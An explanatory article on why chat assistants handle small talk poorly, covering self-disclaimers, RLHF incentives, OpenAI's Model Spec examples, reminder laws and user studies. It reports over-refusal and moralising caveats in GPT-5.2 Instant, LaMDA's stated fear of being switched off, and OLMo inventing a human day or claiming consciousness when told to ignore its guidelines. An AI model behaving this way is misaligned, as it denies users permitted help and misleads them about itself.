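# Why small talk is hard for chat assistants: self-disclaimers and drift in long conversations

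## What small talk asks of a chat assistant

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that converse with users, answer questions, write text and carry out tasks on request. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train the model further to reply helpfully as an assistant. Small talk is conversation for company or rapport, with no task to finish. Assistants have often been worse at it than their skill at harder things would suggest. Some answer a friendly question by saying they are machines, and some turn the chat into advice. In long conversations, some change character or grow more intense.

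### The moves of small talk

*How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (Doğruöz and Skantze, 2021) takes its definition of small talk from a 1996 study by the communication researchers Daena Goldsmith and Leslie Baxter. They had 48 university students log their conversations for a week and sorted the entries into 39 kinds of "speech event". Small talk was the least involving kind, and it serves to pass time and avoid being rude. Speakers in small talk tend to let an odd or disconnected remark go.

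A typical exchange opens with a greeting and some form of "how are you". One person mentions something minor about their day, the other responds and asks back, the topic changes once or twice, and somebody ends the conversation. In one of the study's transcripts, two people make small talk before getting to the soup recipe that one of them is there to teach. The teacher mentions having just had dinner, and the partner asks what it was and whether it was good. The teacher says it was leftovers after a long day, then asks, "How about you?"

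An assistant can make several of these moves without saying anything false. Greetings and goodbyes are conventions, and changing the topic doesn't require a personal history. Answering "how are you" and telling something about oneself are harder, because people do both by talking about their own lives. An assistant has no day to report, since in an ordinary chat product it produces nothing between messages. Questions of taste are harder still, because it is disputed whether a language model has preferences.

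So the assistant can invent a life, point out that it has none, find something true to say about the subject at hand, or keep asking the user questions. Asking questions is honest enough, but a conversation in which only one side tells anything soon feels like an interview.

### Chatbots that learned from social conversation

The chatbots that came just before today's assistants made up personal lives for themselves. Google's Meena, from 2020, learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 40 billion words of social media conversation. Facebook released its rival, Blender, in April of the same year. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) describes how Blender was trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and then on smaller sets of conversations written by paid online workers. Two of those sets were small talk, or very close to it.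 In one, pairs of workers each played a character described in a few sentences and got to know one another. In the other, workers responded with empathy to a personal story.

The resulting chatbot kept conversations going by making up answers to any question about itself. When the tester in Doğruöz and Skantze's study said hello, Blender replied that it had just got home from work at a grocery store. Roller and colleagues observed that if a user mentioned a dog, their models tended to say they had one too and loved walking it.

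Roller and colleagues showed judges pairs of complete conversations, one between a person and a chatbot and one between two people, and asked which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation. The version of Blender with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) won 49% of these comparisons, and Meena won 28%. The human conversations came from Google employees, who may have had more to say to each other than strangers would. Against conversations between paid online workers, Blender won 56% of comparisons, though its lead was not statistically significant.

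Roller and colleagues did not believe they were nearly as close to solving the problem as these numbers implied. Their test conversations began with "Hi!", ran to about 14 messages, counting both sides, and rarely went deep into anything. Judges saw each conversation separately, so they could not notice that the chatbot asked everyone the same questions. Blender used the phrase "have any hobbies" 34 times across 100 conversations, while the phrase never occurred in a human sample of equal size. The researchers suspected that longer chats would expose more faults, but when they doubled the length to 28 messages and compared the second halves with the shorter chats, they found no significant drop. They took this to mean that the conversations had to be longer still, or that judges had to read them whole.

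Doğruöz and Skantze lean towards the view that such chatbots had mastered small talk and failed only at other kinds of conversation. They ran a pilot study that tested Blender on a wider range. One tester held 16 kinds of conversation with Blender, including making plans, breaking bad news and asking a favour, and then repeated them with a human stranger. Judges rated each pair on a scale from −3 (definitely the chatbot) to 3 (definitely the human). They preferred the human in every kind except persuasion, where the average rating was zero.

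The human also beat Blender at small talk, by an average of 1.8, the same margin as for making plans and a wider one than for making a joint decision. Blender did worst at breaking bad news and discussing recent events, where every judge gave the human the top score. The pilot can't settle much because it had only one tester, who knew which partner was the chatbot. It does show Blender straying from the topic when a conversation has a purpose. When asked to decide with its partner how to spend 1,000 dollars, it started talking about its hobbies and a cat called Mittens. The pilot adds no evidence that Blender was good at small talk, which still comes only from the earlier comparison by Roller and colleagues.

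### Why "talk about anything" shrinks to small talk

Doğruöz and Skantze have firmer evidence for another claim, that the usual tests of these chatbots contained almost nothing except small talk. They had two annotators label 50 of the published Meena conversations, and both classed 44 as small talk. The annotators then labelled 50 conversations between pairs of Google employees, who had also received no instructions about what to discuss, and classed 49 as small talk. So the narrowness did not come from people's low expectations of a machine.

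Skantze and Doğruöz (2023), in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, explain this using common ground, a concept they take from the psycholinguist Herbert Clark. Common ground is what two speakers know or assume together, including why they are talking. Strangers who chat at a bus stop both know they are passing the time, so they can tell what would be suitable to say. A person facing an empty chat window and told to talk about anything has no such guidance. The nearest human equivalent would be a phone line that connects you to a random stranger. People in that position fall back on pets and hobbies. A chatbot built to talk about any topic, called an "open-domain" chatbot, therefore ends up having very limited conversations, which is the paradox of the title.

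The finding may not apply to longer conversations, since the ones studied were short and might have developed further with a few more minutes. Skantze and Doğruöz are also unsure whether to call them small talk. Real small talk depends on a shared situation too, and they allow that chat without any common ground may be a separate activity that has no name yet.

Chat assistants open with the same empty window as earlier chatbots, but they have a purpose. Skantze and Doğruöz point out that OpenAI told early users of ChatGPT very little about what to expect. People learned by using it that it answered questions, helped with text and code, and declined to make small talk. The shared understanding became that the user asks and the assistant helps. A plain "hi" fits badly into that arrangement, and the assistant's character is barely specified, with no history or tastes.

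### How developers make an assistant

Development starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. A base model will join a friendly chat much as Blender did, including talk of weekend plans, because such chats continue that way in its training text. Post-training turns this model into an assistant. Commonly, people first write good replies to sample messages, and the model learns to imitate them.

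The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare replies to the same message, and the developers use their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher on the reward model. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022 and later for ChatGPT. Skantze and Doğruöz point out that the resulting behaviour is specific to the instructions the raters received.

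In the standard form, the reward model gives each reply a number *r*, and training fits these numbers to the raters' choices through the formula

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If nine in ten raters prefer reply A, the two replies' scores should end up about 2.2 apart, and training clearly pushes the assistant towards replies like A. If the raters split evenly, the gap is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the comparison.

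A rater can usually check the response to a request, for example by running the code or seeing whether a summary leaves out the main point. Doğruöz and Skantze note that researchers evaluate task-oriented dialogue by task success and efficiency, and that open chat has no such measure. Suppose a user writes that it has been raining all day. One reply sympathises and another asks whether the user likes the rain. A rater has little reason to favour either, so the choice may depend on small differences in tone or length, or on the general rules in the rating instructions. Where those rules reward helpfulness and accuracy, offering help looks safer than falsely claiming to have walked in the rain.

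This is an inference from how the method works, but the Blender experiments lend it some support. Roller and colleagues took one model and changed only the minimum length of its replies, to 20 tokens. Judges found the version with longer replies more engaging in 83% of comparisons. The same change raised Blender's win rate against Meena from 50% to 75%. The researchers also altered the training to discourage Blender's stock phrases. Uses of "Do you have" fell from 110 to 60, compared with 6 in the human sample, but the judges' engagement ratings barely changed. These judges were evaluating finished conversations, and their verdicts were not used in training. If they had been, the model would have learned to write longer messages and keep asking about hobbies.

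### Turns and context

Before each reply, the software puts together the context, which is all the text that the model reads. It usually begins with a system prompt, the instructions that the company or developer has placed before the conversation. After that come the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, in order. The model then writes its reply one token at a time. If *x* is the context and *y* the reply, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on *x* and on the tokens already written:

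P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model's parameters don't change during the conversation. Any continuity between turns comes from the context, which includes the model's own earlier replies as well as the user's messages.

In 2020, Roller and colleagues noted that models of this type tend to copy their context, so even one trained on carefully filtered text could reply offensively to an offensive user. Blender's agreeable claims to own a dog may well have the same origin. Despite this tendency, Blender did not always keep track of what users said, and would sometimes ask what pets a user had after the user had mentioned a dog. It could read only the last 128 tokens, perhaps a hundred words, so nothing it wrote could influence it for long. Current assistants can keep many thousands of words of conversation in context.

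When the user has asked for something, the request stays in the context and guides each new reply. Small talk has no such request, so the model has little to guide it besides the tone and content of the preceding turns. If one reply gushes a little, the model has that example to follow when it writes the next.

### How common small talk is

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Greetings and casual chit-chat accounted for about 2%, according to the summary in Rediff's *How The World Uses ChatGPT* (2025). People were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, so chit-chat would account for around 50 million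 of them.

The 2% probably misses some small talk. Deming (2025), who co-wrote the study, explains in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that a language model sorted each message into exactly one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. A joke in the middle of a coding session could easily be counted as coding. The researchers also sorted messages by intent. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 49% for asking and 40% for doing, which leaves about 11% for expressing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends this classification to September 2026, defines expressing as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action. These messages make no request of the assistant, though not all of them are small talk.

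*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, covers about 4.5 million conversations, of which 2.9% were "affective", meaning that an emotional or psychological need had prompted them. Most of these were requests for advice or coaching, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. A chat about the weather would not count as affective without such a need, so the 2.9% figure is a poor measure of small talk. Anthropic also noticed that longer counselling and coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the user had come for something else.

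OpenAI's *From asking to doing*, published in August 2026, puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than one billion, up from about 700 million weekly users in July 2025.

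## ChatGPT's statement that it has no feelings

In the months after its release in November 2022, ChatGPT often responded to people who asked how it was doing by saying that, as an AI language model, it had no feelings. This is a self-disclaimer, a statement by a chatbot that it is an AI, or that it lacks feelings, opinions or a life, made before or instead of a reply to the user. Two years earlier, the chatbot Blender would have said it had just come home from work. Developers had seen chatbots invent lives like this, and some wrote rules to stop it.

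### Rules against claiming a human life

In September 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an early set of 23 rules along with Sparrow, a research chatbot. The rules barred Sparrow from pretending to have a body or a human identity with a birthplace, family and memories, and from claiming preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs. Another rule barred it from building a relationship with the user.

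DeepMind's raters worked from the same rules. A rater would chat with Sparrow, try to make it break a particular rule, and mark whether it had. DeepMind used these marks to train a second model that estimated how likely a reply was to break a rule. Reinforcement learning used both this estimate and the score from an ordinary reward model. Raters who tried to trick the finished Sparrow still succeeded 8% of the time.

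None of these rules requires a chatbot to deny having feelings. A sensible rater might accept "Fine, thanks, how was your day?" because it makes no serious claim about feelings. But the raters were looking for violations, and a chatbot that says it has no feelings can't be accused of claiming any. This kind of training therefore probably favours the disclaimer, even if nobody asks for it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in May 2023, includes principles adapted from several of Sparrow's rules. A language model reads two replies and one principle, then picks the reply that fits the principle better. Its choices replace some of the human ratings used to train the reward model. Under one principle, the model picks the reply least likely to imply that the assistant has preferences, feelings, opinions or a human life history. Under another, it picks the reply that most accurately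 presents the assistant as an AI.

Both principles favour a statement that an AI has no feelings over "Doing well, thanks!", so training on them pushes the assistant towards the disclaimer. The constitution also had principles against preachy and condescending replies, which pushed somewhat the other way.

OpenAI published no comparable list when it launched ChatGPT, and the origin of ChatGPT's own wording is harder to trace.

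### How the phrase spread

The wording soon turned up in models that OpenAI had not made. In early 2023, researchers and hobbyists found that they could build a cheap assistant by training an existing model on ChatGPT's replies. Vicuna, one of the best known, was trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Models trained this way picked up the disclaimers too. Some hobbyists searched their data for "As an AI language model" and deleted the replies that contained it. Later developers fine-tuned models to give human-like replies.

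In December 2023, xAI's assistant Grok refused a user's request, citing OpenAI's policy. An xAI engineer explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that Grok had picked some of it up by accident. Web text could plausibly explain a stray phrase, but it may not be enough to make an assistant repeat the disclaimer regularly.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, searched for such phrases in two huge text collections for training base models, the Pile and Dolma, and in two much smaller sets for post-training. The Pile dates from before conversations with assistants were common online. Dolma is newer and includes some. Both post-training sets belong to OLMo 2, whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. The table gives the counts per billion tokens.

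| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example conversations | Pairs of better and worse replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase is nearly 10,000 times as common in the example conversations as in Dolma. Those conversations are based on Tülu 3, a public collection that includes exchanges between ordinary users and OpenAI's GPT-4, so copying is a likely explanation here too.

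Šekrst then tested the model at each stage of training by giving it the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measuring the probability of various next words. The finished base model, trained on four trillion tokens, assigned a 96% probability to "access" and about 0.1% to "feelings", completing the sentence the way people usually complete "I don't have". After training on the example conversations, only about 0.65 billion tokens, the model assigned 25% to "feelings", roughly level with "access" and "opinions".

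Šekrst had predicted that web text from the chatbot era would teach the base model this formula, but it did not. The models she tested have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a much larger one might retain more from rare examples. For OLMo 2, at least, the habit came from text selected for training an assistant.

### Asking a model about itself

The same study compares how base and post-trained models answer questions about their own minds. Šekrst took ten statements, including "I have feelings" and "I enjoy conversations like this", and presented each in five ways, which she calls frames. One was a plain question with a space for the answer. Another was a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question. A third quoted the statement and began a sentence about what had generated it, which the model had to complete. A fourth was the start of a report on how "the model" had answered. In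 the last, the question followed a statement that the model had no inner life. She sampled each combination 25 times, which gave 1,250 replies for each version of a model.

A program sorted the replies by keyword into denials (such as "I am not"), assertions (such as "I feel"), hedges (such as "perhaps"), deflections (such as "what do you think") and everything else.

The base models rarely spoke as an AI. Pythia, an older model trained on the Pile, did so in 62 of 42,500 replies, and Šekrst read all 62 and judged them to be accidents. Pythia usually wrote as a person, such as someone being interviewed about meditation. The OLMo 2 base model spoke as an AI somewhat more often, but 74% of those cases came from the story frame. It could write lines for a fictional chatbot without speaking as an AI by default.

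Post-training raised the share of OLMo 2's replies in which it referred to itself as an AI from 1.8% to about 34%. On the plain question, assertions fell from 30% in the base model to 25% after training on the example conversations, 12% after further training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 8% in the released model.

The denials depended heavily on how the question was worded. The released model denied being conscious 23 times in 25 when asked "Are you conscious?", but asserted that it was conscious 19 times in 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. It never hedged or deflected in response to either question. When Šekrst asked the model for a diary entry about its day, it described a human day in 24 of 25 cases, with activities such as walks by a river and a jog through the park.

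OLMo 2 responded to the diary request, which is closer to small talk than the question about consciousness, by making up a life much as Blender had. It had learned to deny an inner life when asked directly, but still invented one elsewhere. Even the direct denials depended on the conversation format. When Šekrst removed the hidden markers that indicate the assistant's turn to write, the model's references to itself as an AI fell from about 34% to 5%.

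Sorting replies by keyword is crude, and Šekrst documents many of the faults. The program classifies any reply containing the word "no" as a denial unless it also matches a hedge, so "I'm doing well, no complaints" would count as denying an inner life. Base models use such words in all kinds of text, so she compares their rates across frames and does not rely on the absolute levels. In the frame that quoted the statement, all 72 of the released model's apparent assertions only repeated the quotation. The archive keeps only the first 300 characters of each reply, so it would omit any doubt expressed later. An earlier version of the program had mostly judged replies by their first sentence, and the final version found keywords in 11,416 replies that the earlier one had left unclassified.

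These errors are unlikely to explain the change from 23 denials to 19 assertions, since those were mostly direct answers to a yes-or-no question. They matter more for measuring self-disclaimers in casual chat, where people often say "no" and "I don't". The study's size is the other limitation, though Šekrst cites work in which Skylar DeTure found that trained denial was a stable pattern across 115 models from more than 25 providers.

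### Why a disclaimer sounds like a refusal

Linguists who study politeness treat refusals as threats to "face", the image of themselves that people want others to respect. A refusal suggests that the request was unwelcome, so people who refuse usually apologise or explain. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to classify how language models refuse. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. After checking GPT-5.5's labels against human ones, they used it to label the 2,461 replies that did not comply.

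Li and colleagues use the label "role-based self-positioning" for wording that draws attention to the model's role, identity or non-human status. The standard example is "As an AI". Their coders had to ignore this phrase when looking for a reason for refusing, so "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request" counts as a refusal with no reason given. A claimed lack of emotions or personhood does count as a reason, classed as something the model is unable to do.

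A typical self-disclaimer is "As an AI, I don't have feelings, but I'm here to help if you have any questions." In this scheme, it contains self-positioning, a reason based on inability, and an offer of help with something else. Li and colleagues found such offers in 55% of the refusals they studied. The user was making small talk and had asked for nothing that needed refusing, but the assistant declined to join in and pointed them back to its services.

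This resemblance is in the form of the replies, and the study does not measure how common disclaimers are in small talk. Under 1% of the refusals cited inability, as expected for requests involving weapons or malware. Self-positioning appeared in 68% of refusals by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, no more than 10% for any other model, and none of GPT-4o's 157 refusals. A model can refuse without mentioning that it is an AI, so developers can train models not to use the phrase.

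*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how much users mind being refused. The researchers showed 599 people in the United States 18 factual questions with AI answers. Some answers were correct, some were false, and for most participants either two or four were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. Even false answers satisfied them more than refusals, although they recognised the false ones as less accurate. Satisfaction with unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2. Adding a short reason raised the average to 1.9 when there were only two refusals. With four, it raised the average only to 1.4, which was not a statistically significant gain. Refusals also did not lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate.

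Small talk is very different from factual questions because people aren't looking for information. If the pattern carries over at all, users may tolerate one explanation that the speaker is an AI, but they will tire of hearing it after every friendly question. The ratings also suggest why developers wanted explicit rules. Raters who prefer a false answer to no answer might well reward an assistant for claiming to have a dog.

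### OpenAI's sad user

By 2025 OpenAI regarded the flat disclaimer as a fault. Its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, includes sample replies marked as acceptable or as violations. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) has an example headed "Empathetic chit-chat", in which a user writes, "I'm feeling a bit sad today, how are you doing?"

OpenAI rejects two replies to a user who is sad. In one, the assistant says that it feels down too, because cosmic rays have been flipping its bits. OpenAI marks this as pretending to have feelings, although the joke suits a machine. The reply also shifts attention from the user to the assistant. In the other, more familiar reply, the assistant says that it is a large language model without feelings but can help answer questions. OpenAI calls this "Not natural or empathetic".

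The approved reply begins "I'm chugging along as always" and says that the assistant is "more interested" in hearing about the user. It then sympathises, asks whether the user wants to talk about it, and offers a distraction as an alternative. "Chugging along" works because it answers the question in the expected way without reporting a mood, and it could also describe an engine. The rest follows the user's lead without assuming that they want advice. Taken literally, though, "more interested" is also a claim about an inner state.

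OpenAI addresses this difficulty in its rules on honesty. The assistant may answer pleasantries such as "how are you?" naturally, as long as it doesn't intend to make the user think it is human and is unlikely to do so. White lies are still forbidden. In OpenAI's example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the assistant must not assure him that she will. He might act on that assurance, whereas a user is unlikely to act on an assistant's reply that it is "chugging along."

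The line is less clear in other examples. In one, a user tells the assistant that it is their favourite AI. OpenAI approves a reply that thanks the user and adds that "it means a lot", and rejects one saying that being a favourite doesn't mean much to a language model. The rejected reply is colder but arguably more accurate. The Spec also lets the assistant say that it "loves humanity", though the same passage forbids pretending to have feelings. OpenAI seems to be relying on users to take these phrases as politeness. Most probably do, but a lonely user may take "it means a lot" literally.

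OpenAI also tells the assistant not to make confident claims about its own consciousness or subjective experience in either direction, and not to raise the subject unprompted. If asked directly whether it is conscious, the assistant should explain that the matter is under debate. OpenAI marks both a firm "yes" and a firm "no" as violations. An assistant that answers "how are you" by saying it has no feelings would break this rule twice, by raising the subject and by claiming to know the answer.

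### "Hello" and "yooooooooo"

By default, OpenAI says the assistant should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend. When a user writes "Hello.", OpenAI approves "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and rejects "Yo! What's up?" with a smiling emoji. When a user writes "yooooooooo", it approves the second reply and rejects the first. OpenAI calls the professional tone a guideline, meaning a default that context can override without explicit instruction, and here the user's casual greeting is enough to override it.

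Users who want casual chat have to signal it. Someone who types only "Hello" in the hope of company gets a friendly greeting with no disclaimer, but, like a help desk's, it is still a request for a task.

OpenAI's other examples show a good understanding of chat. When a user mentions that a friend is throwing a pizza-making party, the assistant in the approved reply asks whether they are making the pizzas from scratch. OpenAI rejects a question about the user's favourite kind of pizza because it ignores what the user has just said. The assistant should not ask questions merely to keep the conversation going, as Blender did. When a user says goodbye, the assistant should say goodbye too, without asking whether it can help with anything else.

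Advice is harder to keep out of replies. When one user complains on a Sunday night about dreading Monday, OpenAI rejects two replies for being too cheerful, but the one it approves also recommends having something to look forward to, such as a good coffee or a playlist.

The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI states in it that the models in its products do not yet fully match that description. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (March 2026) published tests for measuring the gap.

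### Fewer preambles, then fewer style rules

On 3 March 2026 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. In the announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI reports that users had complained that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused questions it could safely answer and sounded preachy. OpenAI also describes that version's tone as sometimes "cringe". OpenAI intended the new model to refuse less, drop moralising introductions and stop using phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

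In one of OpenAI's comparisons, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply begins with an explanation of what it can't help with, while GPT-5.3 Instant's begins with the variables it needs. Meta had a similar problem with needless refusals when it trained a model for social chat.

In another comparison, closer to small talk, a user writes, "why can't i find love in san francisco". The older model's reply opens with reassurance that the user is not broken. OpenAI presents the newer reply as an improvement because it skips this reassurance, although its first sentence still includes the point that there usually isn't something wrong with the person. The older reply then gives six numbered explanations and the newer one gives nine, and both end with diagnostic questions. Both are long analyses, unsuited to someone who wanted a bit of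 sympathy or a joke.

None of OpenAI's comparisons includes a statement about the model's own feelings. The caveats OpenAI removed were about safety or the user's presumed state of mind. Like self-disclaimers, these caveats delay the reply, and training against them may also reduce self-disclaimers, but the announcement is not evidence that it did. OpenAI gives percentages for the drop in factual errors but no figure for the drop in unnecessary refusals, which it calls significant.

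OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision retired much of the detailed style guidance and added a default on following relevant social norms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new edition calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

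The examples of the sad user, the two greetings and the pizza party all came from the style guidance, so they are probably gone. But the permission to answer pleasantries naturally was among the rules on honesty, and honesty is still one of the five values. An ordinary answer to "how are you" also seems to fall under the new default on social norms. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar", which suggests that OpenAI has not gone back to favouring disclaimers.

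Retiring the examples has a drawback that OpenAI described in 2025, when it wrote that a model could in theory work out such defaults from general principles, but that doing so on the fly was impractical and made its behaviour less predictable. A year later, OpenAI trusts its models' judgment more. Small talk will test that judgment, because a principle such as care does not settle whether it is acceptable for a machine to say it is "chugging along".

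### The case for disclaimers

The statement "I'm an AI" is true, and some people need to hear it. In June 2022 a Google engineer published conversations in which LaMDA, the company's dialogue model, said it had a deep fear of being switched off. Google suspended him within days and dismissed him the following month, as Šekrst recounts. The engineer knew he was talking to a machine, but an elderly user or a child might not, and an assistant that mentions its weekend doesn't help them realize it.

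Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a broader argument in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He says developers can already combine fluent language, memory and a consistent personality into what he calls "seemingly conscious AI". He is less concerned with whether such a system is conscious than with many people believing it is. He expects some of them to become deeply attached and to campaign for AI rights, to the detriment of people and animals whose suffering is not in doubt. He wants companies to build AI that presents itself only as AI and never claims feelings, and he suggests including moments that deliberately break the illusion.

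Most of this argues against claiming feelings, and OpenAI's approved reply to the sad user is largely consistent with it. Breaking the illusion goes further than avoiding such claims, and a self-disclaimer is the obvious way to do it. Suleyman's worry also applies well to small talk, because people get used to an assistant's manner in friendly, idle conversation, when they aren't checking its claims.

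Honesty is a weaker reason for an assistant to say "I have no feelings" than to say "I'm an AI". Šekrst argues that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. Raters and training data determined the sentence, and nobody involved could check it against the model's internal states. The denial could still be true, and many people think it obviously is, for reasons that don't depend on what a chatbot says. But an assistant that recites it is presenting its developer's position as a personal report. Anthropic has moved away from such denials since 2023. According to Šekrst, its later constitution asks Claude to remain uncertain about its own consciousness.

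### Reminder laws and lonely users

Two American states require companion chatbots, which are built for an ongoing personal relationship with the user, to give a version of the disclaimer. Under New York's law, in effect since November 2025, operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues, though the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might otherwise believe the chatbot was human. For users the operator knows to be minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

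Both laws cover only identity, so neither requires a chatbot to deny having feelings. Because the duty falls on the operator, a notice on the screen could probably satisfy it without interrupting the chatbot's replies. Most small talk ends long before three hours have passed, and the repeated reminders are aimed at people who talk to a companion for much of an evening.

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and the social scientist Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that such reminders may harm the people they are meant to protect. They say that people who seek out a companion chatbot generally know it is a machine and become attached anyway, whereas the laws assume that users become attached because they forget this. Some confide in it because it isn't a person who could judge them or gossip. Reminding isolated users that their one source of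 support is not human may deepen their loneliness. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also raise the possibility that a reminder that the chatbot doesn't share their world could drive distressed users who long to be with it towards suicide.

They want research into when and how to remind people what a chatbot is, and they don't want companies to hide it. They say a reminder might do little harm in a chat about the weather but a lot in a conversation about grief. They rely largely on related findings about loneliness and attachment, because there was little direct evidence on whether mandated reminders help or harm.

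The closest experiments varied what people believed about their partner from the start. In a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, 98 participants talked about themselves to a partner described as either a person or a chatbot. The partner was always a person. Participants benefited as much from talking about their feelings when they thought their partner was a chatbot as when they thought it was a person.

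In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak published a study in which people described a personal situation and received a written response. Responses written by an AI made people feel more heard than responses written by humans, but the same response made people feel less heard when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Neither experiment interrupted a conversation with a reminder or followed people who had already spent months with an AI companion.

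## People chatting with assistants in experiments

Few researchers have asked people to make small talk with an assistant and measured how the conversation went. In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) did so as a first step towards building a robot that could chat. They wanted to know whether a simple instruction was enough to make existing models good at small talk.

Three volunteers held 150 conversations over 15 days with ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's LLaMA-2. In the system prompt, the researchers told each model to be a friendly companion that makes casual small talk. The volunteers typed into a plain text window, did not know which model was replying, and kept each conversation going for at least ten turns.

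Two research assistants then rated all 1,547 messages, including the volunteers' own, without being told who wrote them. Four of the ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, covered wordiness, tone, specificity and coherence (keeping to related subjects). They correspond to linguists' description of small talk as brief, pleasant, general and loosely on one theme. The other four covered the purpose of a message: giving information, offering help, expressing feelings or opinions, and encouraging the other person to talk. The researchers converted these four ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

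| Rating | Models' average | Volunteers' average | Change in the models' replies per step (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordiness (1–5) | 4.55 | 1.23 | +0.10 |
| Specificity (1–5) | 4.54 | 1.66 | +0.11 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 1.88 | 4.56 | −0.10 |
| Tone (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.99 | none |
| Informative (0–1) | 0.37 | 0.01 | +0.18 |
| Offering help (0–1) | 0.31 | 0.00 | +0.005 |
| Expressive (0–1) | 0.16 | 0.60 | none |
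| Drawing the other out (0–1) | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.03 |

The volunteers wrote short, general messages about their feelings and opinions, and never offered the models any help. The models wrote long, detailed replies full of information. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote most like the volunteers overall, but was also the least predictable.

### What the coefficients mean

The last column of the table comes from a regression, which fits a straight line to the ratings:

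rating = starting level + β × position in the conversation

The full version also allows for differences between conversations and between models. A β of 0.10 for wordiness means the wordiness rating rose by an average of 0.1 points with each step through the conversation.

The conversations averaged about ten messages, so the model wrote about five of them. If the steps include both sides' messages, the model's first and last replies are about eight steps apart, and wordiness rose by 0.8 of a point. If they include only the model's replies, it rose by 0.4. Both figures are small compared with the 3.3-point gap between the models and the volunteers. The line also implies that the models' first replies scored above 4. So most of the problem was present from the start, and drift made it somewhat worse. The ratings may understate the drift, because scores that are already 4 or 5 have little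 room to rise.

The figure for informativeness is harder to interpret, because a rise of 0.18 per step would cross a scale from 0 to 1 in under six steps. The researchers may have calculated it from the original five-point ratings. The models offered help from the beginning, and these offers hardly increased, while the amount of information grew.

Ramnauth and colleagues treat the drift as a sign that the models "forget" their system prompt. The models may also have been copying their own earlier replies, which were already long and detailed. Or the conversations may have become more serious, since some moved on to career planning and personal philosophy. The researchers give no coefficients for the volunteers, so it is unclear whether their messages also became longer and more specific. With only three volunteers, one person's habits could have had a large effect on the results.

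### How chat turned into advice

The excerpts show chats failing in several ways. In one, a volunteer mentioned a hiking trip, and the model wished them a fantastic weekend and wrote that "if there's anything else I can help you with, feel free to ask". The volunteer could not see how to continue without forcing it. The model had replied as if the hike were a completed request and given the volunteer nothing to respond to. OpenAI's Model Spec later ruled out this kind of offer when a user says goodbye.

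Another volunteer mentioned learning the piano. A single reply from the model included questions about why they had started, whether a particular moment had inspired them, what they found difficult and what they liked to play. The volunteer found this hard to follow. Replies like this probably explain the low coherence ratings, since each question makes sense by itself but together they take the conversation in several directions at once.

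An exchange about phones shows the model's drift into advice most clearly. After a volunteer gave an opinion, the model explained that switching to an iPhone can be easier if many of your friends have one. The information was harmless, but the volunteer wrote, "I felt I was reprimanded for conveying an opinion." Friends usually respond to an opinion with one of their own, so an explanation can sound like a correction even when it doesn't contradict anything.

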